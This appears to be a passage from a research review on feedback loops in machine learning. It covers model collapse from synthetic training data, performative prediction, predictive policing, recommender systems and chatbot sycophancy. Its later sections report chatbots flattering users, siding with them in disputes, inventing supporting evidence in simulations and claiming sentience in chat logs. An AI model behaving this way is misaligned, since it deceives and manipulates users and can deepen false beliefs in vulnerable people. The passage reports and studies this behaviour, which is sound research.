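The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The difference arises because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the weights by 1/n as much as it would alone. Squaring that shift gives 1/n².

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which the data set grows at the same rate but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The table shows the error as a multiple of its value in the first generation. The figures for the intermediate case are approximations for data sets with many more examples than inputs.

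| Generation | New data replace old | Growing set, latest output only | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A larger data set slows the growth of the error, but the error stays bounded only if the earlier data stay in the training set. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the same difference in the model's weights, which drift without limit when new output replaces the earlier data but settle when it is added to them.

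Experiments with neural networks mostly agree that models stay stable when generated data is added to the original data instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on short children's stories. Replacing the stories with model output raised the error with each generation, while adding the output to them kept the error level or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the benefit of keeping them did not depend on human authorship. A model of molecular shapes also stayed stable over eight generations when data accumulated. With pictures of faces, however, accumulation only slowed the rise in error, and later models no longer generated details such as glasses.

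Limiting a model's average error doesn't guarantee that its output stays varied. In experiments in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), diversity fell by 22 per cent over 50 generations even when the data set kept expanding. More fresh data slowed the fall but didn't stop it. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between limiting the damage, so that it levels off, and preventing it, so that later models are at least as good as the first.

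Part of the dispute is over how to define model collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a review that found eight definitions. The same loop can count as collapsing if the definition is based on lost variety, but as stable if the definition requires error to grow without limit.

### A fixed share of real data

Another option is to include some new real data in every generation. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a loop in which a share α of each training set is real and the rest comes from the previous model. The real data helps because only the synthetic share passes on the previous model's error, so the gain is 1 − α. If each round of training adds the same small error, the total settles at 1/α times that amount, which is ten times with 10 per cent real data and twice with 50 per cent.

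Real training is less predictable, because the error a model adds can depend on how far it has already drifted. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), one theoretical study found that retraining is stable if the first model is close enough to the real data and the share of real data is large enough. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* cites work in which even a small share of synthetic data significantly reduced performance, so no single share is safe for every model.

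*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes collapse as generally irreversible. That fits a closed loop, where a lost word cannot be recovered, but a developer who has kept the original data can train on it again.

### When random numbers repeat

The theory predicts gradual decline if the data sets are large, yet the output of some language models fills with repeated phrases within ten generations. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) identifies an unexpected cause in vLLM, a program for running language models. To draw a token, vLLM assigns a random number to every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A seed determines these random numbers, and researchers often fix it to make their results reproducible.

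If all requests in a batch share one seed, they get the same random numbers at each step. A token that gets a very small number at the third step will then appear third in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the token more probable. If the next generation reuses the seed, the token gets the same advantage again and appears even more often, so random errors that should average out add up in one direction.

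Liu and Han retrained StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text for three generations. With the same seed each time, the share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When they changed the seed for each generation, it fell only to 0.95, and when each request had its own seed, it stayed above 0.99. Seven models from five families lost variety quickly with the repeated seed, ending between 0.045 and 0.38, but all stayed at 0.98 or higher with separate seeds.

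The models had also learned the phrases in training. When Liu and Han gave the third-generation StableLM model a separate seed for each request, its texts regained most of their variety, but 46 per cent still opened with the phrase that had become dominant.

This fault doesn't explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, who used beam search, which doesn't normally draw random tokens. Even with separate seeds, five of Liu and Han's eight models drifted slowly, and three became incoherent within three generations while their word sequences remained varied. But Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the published data of a peer-reviewed collapse study, so some reports of very fast collapse may be due more to the sampling software than to the training loop.

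### Passing on weights as well as data

In many experiments, each generation starts from the same base model and is trained on text from earlier generations. A developer could instead keep training the latest model. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches over 50 generations, using 1,000 short passages of technical writing. They measured variety with the log-determinant of a matrix built from the outputs' embeddings. This value falls when the outputs spread out less in some directions.

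The measure fell by 151 when every generation restarted from the base model and by 1,537 when the weights carried over. For embeddings with 384 dimensions, this is a loss of roughly a third of the variance in a typical dimension in the first case and 98 per cent in the second. When the weights carried over, the decline sped up at around generation 20, which Gu and colleagues attribute to whole types of output disappearing from the training data.

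The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. A second, more conservative measure fell by 142 when models restarted but by only 2 when weights carried over, so it did not capture the larger decline. Fifty rounds of further training on 1,000 passages might narrow a model even if people had written all of them. A comparison group trained for just as long on human-written text would show how much of the decline comes from the synthetic data.

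### Drift towards what a model already expects

Finite sampling has no preferred direction, so two chains of models could retain different words. Guo and colleagues argue that models also drift in a predictable direction, as languages do when each generation of speakers learns from the last. They draw on a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish about learners who combine what they observe with a prior, their initial expectations. In a chain of such learners, the result converges to the prior, whatever the first learner observed.

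For example, suppose each learner's prior is equivalent to ten examples, split evenly between two word orders, and each learner sees 100 examples from the previous generation. If the first order starts at 90 per cent, its expected share falls to about 65 per cent after ten generations and 56 per cent after twenty. Each generation closes about 9 per cent of the remaining gap between the expected share and an even split.

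Guo and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, restarting from the base model each time, and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Theories of cultural transmission predict that this consistency should first rise, because regular patterns are easier to learn, and then fall, because nothing rewards clear communication. When the process started with ordinary text, the consistency score peaked at 0.47 in generation 3 and dropped to 0.31 by generation 10.

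The team repeated the experiment with artificially regular text to check that the early rise didn't come only from removing irregularities. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. That rise is too small to be strong evidence, but both chains ended at almost the same level despite their different starting points, as would be expected if they were converging to a shared prior. A shared prior would be another way for models to become more alike without exchanging data.

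### Where real data has to enter

Models can also learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with an arrow from each source to the models that learn from it. A stable source is either natural data or a model that no longer changes. The paper defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would produce.

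In one example from Wu and colleagues, a model learns only from its own output and collapses. Another model learns from that one and from a stable source, and it also collapses because the first model keeps adding errors. A third learns only from a model that itself learns from stable sources, and it does not collapse. Whether a model collapses therefore depends on whether every model in the chain is ultimately connected to a stable source. Wu and colleagues proved this for linear regression and a broad class of statistical models, assuming that all the models are meant to learn the same thing. A model trained on several languages or specialist fields might have good data for some and not for others.

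Errors can also enter before training begins. Medical researchers may have thousands of measurements per patient and use a quick screening test to choose which ones to give a model. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied what happens when the answers used for screening come from earlier models. Their main example has 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. Over successive generations, the screening tests chose different genes from those they chose using real answers. Models then made worse predictions even when trained on real answers, because screening had already removed useful genes.

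Accumulating data doesn't always prevent this. More examples make the screening scores more precise, but if the accumulated answers rank an irrelevant gene above a relevant one, the scores only reproduce that wrong order more reliably. Keeping a fixed share of real answers preserves some of the original signal, but the scores then don't become more precise with each generation.

### What filtering adds and removes

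Developers can usually filter a model's outputs before training on them. If an output has probability p and the filter accepts it with probability r, its share of the filtered data is proportional to p·r. Rejecting wrong answers can therefore make the filtered data more accurate than the model's unfiltered output. A filter that accepts every output equally often leaves the proportions unchanged.

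*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared filters for models that write computer programs. In each round, a model generated programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. Some filters were independent of the model, such as checking that a program compiles (can be translated into a form the computer can run). Others relied on the model's own judgement.

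All the models ended up solving fewer test problems than at the start. The independent checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but a program that compiles can still give the wrong answer. The models' own judgements became less reliable over time. In the clearest case, a model that approved or rejected each of its own programs gave higher approval scores as its accuracy fell. This filter changed along with the model and eventually rejected too few programs to help.

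A different model can be a more useful check. Guo and colleagues used the larger Llama-2-13B to score each passage on tasks such as answering questions about it and summarising it, then kept the best 70 per cent. This preserved the link between meaning and sentence structure, while keeping a random 70 per cent did not. A scoring model from another family had the same effect, so the benefit didn't depend on the two Llama models having similar biases.

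Filtering alone can also narrow the data. Suppose two styles of correct program start out equally common, and a filter accepts 90 per cent of one and 80 per cent of the other. If each generation reproduces the filtered proportions exactly, the first style will make up 91 per cent of the programs after 20 generations. Training on scored outputs causes similar narrowing. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) cites a theoretical result of this kind, in which repeated selection concentrates probability on preferred outputs and reduces variety.

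*When AI Eats Itself* (2024) illustrates the effect with handwritten digits. The images got worse in an unfiltered loop and became less varied when only the best were kept for the next generation. A filter is therefore most useful when it tests for something the model gets wrong, such as whether a program returns the correct result, and treats equally good outputs alike.

### What is known about real training sets

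Synthetic text has reached the sources developers use. Wu and colleagues cite evidence of it on websites, in test sets and in the work of people paid to label data. Developers also train models on it deliberately, for instance in distillation, which can work well.

The total amount of model-written text in training data is much harder to establish. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, write that anyone using a large web crawl must assume it contains an unknown amount of such text. Some developers don't disclose their sources, so *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) could list training data only for models whose developers had disclosed it.

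Myakala and colleagues built a method that screens for synthetic text by checking for a smaller vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and unusually similar predictability scores across language models. In a small training test, adding synthetic text did not reduce accuracy. When the team filtered out more text than was synthetic, they also discarded human writing. Legal, medical and programming texts are easy to flag by mistake because they are naturally repetitive. The experiment used small models and only one generation of synthetic text, so it is weak evidence about longer loops.

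Unlike ordinary development, closed loops often leave out new human text, use small models and train on unselected output. A company can keep its older data, buy new material and test each model before release. People also choose which chatbot answers to publish and often edit them first. But these safeguards may not preserve rare knowledge, which a quality filter could remove because it looks unusual.

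None of these experiments followed successive versions of a commercial chatbot, so they don't establish whether collapse happens in deployed models. Standard test scores might not reveal it early. In the experiments in *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), entropy fell well before those scores got worse. A drop in variety between two commercial models wouldn't be clear evidence of collapse either, because reinforcement learning can also reduce variety. A developer could separate the causes by running the previous section's test on base models trained with and without earlier models' output, and checking them for rare facts and unusual styles. Comparing text from before and after chatbots became common wouldn't be enough, because the two collections would also differ in subject matter.

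## When predictions change the data they are later judged by

A model can influence its own training data without generating any of it. If a bank's model predicts that a customer may not repay a loan, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. If the customer defaults, the bank records a real default that the prediction helped cause. When the bank retrains the model on such records, the model's earlier predictions affect its later ones through the customers' behavior.

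### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative, and proved when repeated retraining settles. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. Each retraining treats the latest data as fixed and chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ),

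where the loss measures prediction error. Whatever the starting point, the models converge to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The curvature, γ, is the least sharply that the loss can bend upwards around its lowest point. The smoothness constant, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data. Retraining two models leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before, so the condition keeps this factor, the loop's gain, below one.

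A loop that doesn't meet the condition may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so with retraining the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic forecast could alternate in the same way if every driver avoided the road it predicted would be busy. The theorem doesn't directly cover neural networks, because their loss usually lacks the required curvature.

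A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose 70 per cent of borrowers in group A and 30 per cent in group B would default if the bank made no distinction between them. The model predicts default rates of 0.5 + θ for A and 0.5 − θ for B, and acting on the prediction raises A's true rate by 0.2θ and lowers B's by the same amount. Starting from θ = 0, retraining moves θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at 0.25. The model then correctly predicts that 75 per cent of group A will default.

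A model with θ = 1/3 has a lower average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188. It predicts an 83 per cent default rate in group A, where the true rate is now 77 per cent. The exaggeration makes the outcomes more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which more than offsets the inaccuracy. Retraining can't find this model because it doesn't account for how a new model changes the data. "Best" means only the lowest prediction error, and more people in group A default under this model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the best and stable models lie close together when the model affects the data only weakly.

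A bank also never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the theory to missing outcomes of this kind. Police records have a similar gap, since officers discover crimes only where they patrol.

### Two districts with equal crime

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this problem as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, and its colour stands for a district. Every day, an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

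Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime and start with one record each. The table shows one possible run, leaving out the days when the officer finds nothing.

| Latest record | Records in A | Records in B | Chance that the next record is from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| A | 4 | 2 | 67% |

The first discovery raises A's share of the patrols by 17 percentage points, but once each district has 100 records, one more in A would raise it by only a quarter of a point. The split therefore settles at a level that depends on chance and the starting records. If each district starts with one record, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 50 per cent chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. If A starts with 60 records and B with 40, A's final share will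 average 60 per cent, even though crime is equal in both districts.

In the urn model, all the patrols end up in one district only when crime rates differ. If patrols find crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other, the second eventually gets every patrol. The proof describes the long run, which can be extremely long. If the districts start with equal records, records never expire and chance variation averages out, the quieter district's records must grow about 3.5 billion-fold before the busier one gets 90 per cent of the patrols.

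The loop is much faster when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and gave each record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. The district with more crime should have received 57 per cent of the patrols, but its share approached 100 per cent within 1,000 days.

The correction discards more records from the district that gets more patrols. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A, 10 go to B, and one patrol in ten finds a crime. Police then record nine crimes in A and one in B. Dropping 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's leaves an average of 0.9 from each. In the urn, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. In every row of the table, the next record kept would then be equally likely to come from A or B. Under this rule, the shares converge to the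 true ratio of crime rates.

Residents' crime reports also limit the runaway feedback, because they don't depend on where police patrol. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60 per cent of the patrols, only three percentage points too many. But this assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. The correction has a similar weakness, because it adjusts for how often officers visit a district but not for how readily they record an offence there.

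*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios, though it could subside for a while when the distribution of crime changed, then grow again. PredPol, a commercial system, was generally fairer and more accurate than the two alternatives tested, but its bias usually grew faster.

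Evidence from police forces is harder to interpret. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, which found that PredPol's predictions for US neighbourhoods were often orders of magnitude higher where most residents weren't white. This could result from a feedback loop, but also from bias in the original records.

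*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where either an algorithm or a human analyst chose the areas to patrol. It found no increase in biased arrests when the algorithm chose the areas. But if the analysts relied on the same crime records, both methods could have been part of the same loop.

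### Recommendations and what people choose

Recommendation systems learn from what people watch or buy, which depends partly on earlier recommendations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each user chose items based on where each item appeared in a list and a rough idea of its value to them. The team compared several common recommendation methods with an ideal one that knew everyone's tastes.

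When a system learned from users' choices only once, similar users briefly made more similar choices than under the ideal system. When the system retrained at every step, users' choices kept growing more alike without benefiting them more. Users who benefited less also tended to become more like their nearest neighbour. The systems had treated every choice as evidence of taste, even when a recommendation had prompted it. In a preliminary test, weighting choices differently to correct for this made users less alike and increased their benefit.

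Later simulations used records of real purchases. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found that recommendations made each Amazon customer's purchases more varied but concentrated total sales on fewer products. The team qualified this result in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which added listening records from the music site Last.fm. Users who followed more recommendations finished with more varied choices than those who followed fewer, but everyone's choices became less varied over the two simulated years.

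That fall isn't good evidence against recommendations, because it happened at every adoption rate tested, including zero. The simulated users' own habits must explain at least part of it. When they chose for themselves, 40 per cent of their options came from items they had chosen before and another 40 per cent from items popular with everyone. The effect of recommendations on how evenly total sales were spread depended on the system and the market. One method raised the Gini coefficient of Amazon sales from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 when users always followed them. The coefficient is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few dominate. On Last.fm the changes were small.

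Three large randomised trials on real platforms also had different results. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) studied 1.1 million customers of a North American retailer. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) tested podcast recommendations on about 850,000 Spotify users. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared an evolving recommendation system with a frozen version among 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days.

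| Trial | Recommendations compared with | Variety for each user | Variety across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar | None | Rose in some cases | Fell |
| Holtz and colleagues | Podcasts popular with similar people | Fell by 11.5% | Rose by 6.0% |
| Aridor and colleagues | The frozen system | 1.2% more titles per user | Concentration of viewing fell by 1.2% |

The different comparisons may explain much of the disagreement. Spotify's personal recommendations replaced lists of hits, so they could easily spread listening more widely. The retailer's recommendations did not replace anything, and they led similar customers to the same products. The retailer's sales of niche items also rose, but its sales of popular items rose more. The Spotify figure for individual variety is weaker evidence of cause and effect because it covers only people who played a podcast, and personalisation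 affected who did so.

At Netflix, the improved recommendation system moved viewing from the most popular 5 per cent of titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half barely gained. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, suggest that a system recommends hits when it has too little data about other titles, and that better algorithms need less data. Total viewing rose by 0.37 per cent, so the new recommendations didn't discourage viewing.

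None of these trials isolated the feedback loop. Spotify didn't update its recommendations during the experiment, so the trial measured only one pass through the loop. The Netflix trial compared two versions of a system that had already learned from years of viewing. It is good evidence that better recommendations can widen what people watch, but it can't show the effect of repeated retraining. To test the loop itself, researchers would retrain one system on all choices and another only on choices made without recommendations, then compare their users over several rounds of retraining.

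### When models label the data

A model affects later training data more directly when it supplies the labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of people who let a program tag their photographs and then post the tagged photographs online, where developers collect them to train the next version. Google's researchers worried about a similar loop in machine translation and began watermarking their system's output.

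Suppose two-thirds of the photographs of female health workers in a collection show nurses, the rest show doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A program that always picks the more likely label tags every new photograph "nurse". If 80 per cent of new photographs are tagged automatically, the share tagged "nurse" in the collection climbs from 67 towards 93 per cent. A program that instead draws labels at random in the original proportions keeps the share at 67 per cent. But its tags are right only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for always choosing "nurse", and any bias in the original collection remains.

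Taori and Hashimoto proved a general limit. Let m be the number of new examples with human labels in each round, k the number with model labels, and δ the most by which training shifts the chosen measure of bias away from its level in the training data. If δ doesn't grow as the data set does, the total shift can't exceed

δ·(m + k)/m.

When the model supplies 80 per cent of the labels, the limit is five times δ, however many rounds follow. The human labels keep small errors from accumulating indefinitely, as the fixed share of real data does in the previous section.

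The researchers then simulated the loop with real neural networks. In a set of images in which half showed dogs, the share that an image classifier labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when the model supplied 80 per cent of the labels. The classifier always chose its top label, but networks that fit their training data very closely often spread their mistakes across labels in roughly the same proportions as the data. The distortion was larger for pictures of activities in which about 70 per cent of the people were labelled female. The share that the model labelled female reached 97 per cent after 16 rounds, but most of that increase came before any feedback began, because the first model already put it at 90 per cent.

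In text generation, the effect also depended on how the model chose its output. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 small on sentence completions for 13 rounds and counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetition. The average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Training the model five times as long on the same data, so that it almost memorised them, reduced the final beam-search average to 0.8. But it raised perplexity on new text from 32 to 599, so sampling is the better remedy where a program can use it.

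## How chatbots and their users reinforce each other

A chatbot's answers can change what users believe, much as recommendations can change what people buy or watch. Suppose a user writes that a colleague may be trying to undermine her. The chatbot agrees that his behaviour sounds hostile, which makes her more confident in her suspicion. Her next message calls him an enemy, and the chatbot's next answer builds on that. This loop runs through the context, which is the conversation text the model uses to generate each answer.

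A slower loop forms through training if the user's ratings or published writing help shape a later model, and that model encourages other users to think the same way. Researchers have measured some of these links much better than others.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A user's view affects the chatbot's answer | Measured in many models |
| The answer affects the user's view | Measured in experiments, mostly within one session |
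| The changed view affects the next message | Visible in chat logs, but without a comparison group |
| The changed view enters later training data | Assumed, though AI-assisted text is common |
| A later model passes the view on to other users | Assumed in theory and simulations |

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer of every post selected, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

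A second test used 3,027 general requests for advice. Among human replies that took a clear position, 39 per cent endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The Stanford team reports that the models did so 48 per cent more often. The chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, so this seems to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models' average at about 87 per cent. That average excludes replies that took no clear position, which made up more than two-thirds of a typical model's replies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

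### How an agreeable answer changes a user's judgement

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some participants got a chatbot that endorsed their actions, and others got one that disapproved. The table shows how much higher or lower the first group's average ratings were than the second group's, on a scale from 1 to 7.

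| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to be from a person or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had received agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

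Random assignment makes this good evidence that the replies caused the difference. But the experiment had no neutral group, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from agreement; disapproval may also have made people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a better comparison for isolating the effect of agreement, an AI that stays impartial and presents several perspectives.

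### How a small bias grows between people and AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a neural network and back to other people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A network trained on their 5,000 answers chose "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

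The network amplified the bias because the answers were so inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a bias of three percentage points added, its bias was also three points. When they used random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. Like the program that tagged every health worker as a nurse, it could learn only which label was more common.

Another 50 people then judged new sets of faces and saw the network's answer after giving their own. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9 per cent beforehand to an average of 56.3 per cent, and reached 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. Because they answered first, they can't simply have copied the network. A group that saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no clear change.

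The bias roughly doubled in one pass from people to the network and back, from 3.1 points in the first group to 6.3 in the last. But Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the last group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have kept growing. People's own bias also faded with practice when they worked alone, which worked against the increase.

The effect of an AI system also depends on its accuracy. In one task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an accurate program. When they worked with a program that overestimated by 25 points, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. They thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

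A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and picked the White man 32 per cent of the time. After they saw generated pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of which showed White men, that share rose to 38 per cent. It didn't rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

### False beliefs that deepen in long chats

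A chatbot's agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people try to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Someone might guess "even numbers that go up by two", and a chatbot that picks examples to fit this guess might offer 8, 10, 12. Those numbers also fit the rule "any three increasing numbers", so they don't help the person choose between the two rules. The person still becomes more confident in their guess if they assume that the chatbot picked the numbers without regard to it.

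*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation of this kind. The user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she states one of them, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of favouring the true claim, and reports one. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever supports her statement, even if it has to invent the evidence. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by the rules of probability.

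If she happens to state the false claim first and the chatbot supports it, her belief in it rises to 60 per cent, so she is more likely to state it again. Two more supporting replies would raise her belief to 69 and then 77 per cent. Once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by 12, her belief passes 99 per cent, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. The chance of ever reaching that point is about 0.8 per cent with an impartial chatbot, but about half of the simulated users reached it within 100 rounds when the chatbot was always sycophantic.

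Forbidding false statements reduces the risk, but the chatbot can still choose which facts to report. Under the same settings, if the user's belief in the false claim is above about 71 per cent, a chatbot that always picks the most agreeable true fact will, on average, push her belief higher. Warnings also help. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to spiral, but when 10 to 50 per cent of its replies were sycophantic, their risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, the sycophancy became easier to notice.

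These results come from simulations of an ideal reasoner with a single source of information, whereas a real user can ask a friend or look something up. The model also describes false confidence, not delusion. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence, but the simulated user would change her mind if she saw enough conflicting evidence.

Evidence from real cases is limited. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Signs of delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages. Conversations tended to continue much longer after either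 side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

Many of the participants came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't show how common such cases are. It also can't show whether affectionate messages prolong conversations or whether people who are already deeply involved both talk longer and write more affectionately. Comparing what the same person wrote after agreeable and sceptical replies would be more informative, though still weaker evidence than an experiment.

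Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Dohnány et al. propose that chatbots' tendencies and users' cognitive biases amplify each other, reinforcing harmful beliefs and further isolating vulnerable people. The chat logs are consistent with this proposal, but they don't establish that the chatbots caused the delusions.

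### Better stories that are more alike

Chatbots can also narrow what people write. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) summarises several experiments on this, including one by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which access to AI-generated ideas raised the creativity ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. If ten writers each replace a mediocre idea with the same better one, every story improves, but all ten now share one idea.

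Padmakumar and He (2024) found that writing varied less from person to person when people worked with a model trained to follow instructions. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT users' ideas were less distinct from one another. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that people who wrote with a model set up to favour one side of a debate later reported attitudes closer to that side.

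Most of these experiments cover a single session or a limited sample, so they can't show whether people's writing stays more alike after they stop using the tool. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long their participants' bias lasted either. The best hint of a lasting effect is a study by Yakura and colleagues, cited by Liapis and Panagopoulos, which found that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. The speakers presumably weren't using a chatbot as they talked. But people also pick up vocabulary from each other, and using these words doesn't mean they have fewer ideas.

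Chatbot use doesn't always go with less variety in what users discuss. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) found that among light users of ChatGPT, those who had more conversations raised more varied subjects, while among heavy users the subjects became less varied. The difference may partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who find it unhelpful tend to leave.

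### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues argue that the slow loop could make one set of beliefs dominant and hard to change, which they call lock-in. In their formal model, a group of people and one AI system all try to estimate the same number. Each person keeps making new, imperfect measurements. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. But the report is partly based on their own earlier estimates, which they count again as if they were new evidence.

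Suppose there are N participants, of whom one is the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. The group locks in to a false estimate if

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1.

The left side is the gain over one trip from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the gain is 0.81, and new measurements eventually correct the early errors. With both weights at 0.11, the gain is 1.21. The influence of the early estimates then grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the new measurements soon have almost no effect.

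"False" here means only that the estimate isn't exactly right. If people's errors are independent, a large group's locked-in estimate averages many early measurements and may be close to the truth. The greater danger is that the group becomes so confident that later evidence can't correct it. The condition also doesn't automatically hold for a chatbot with a billion users, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when a source combines very many, as Qiu and colleagues note.

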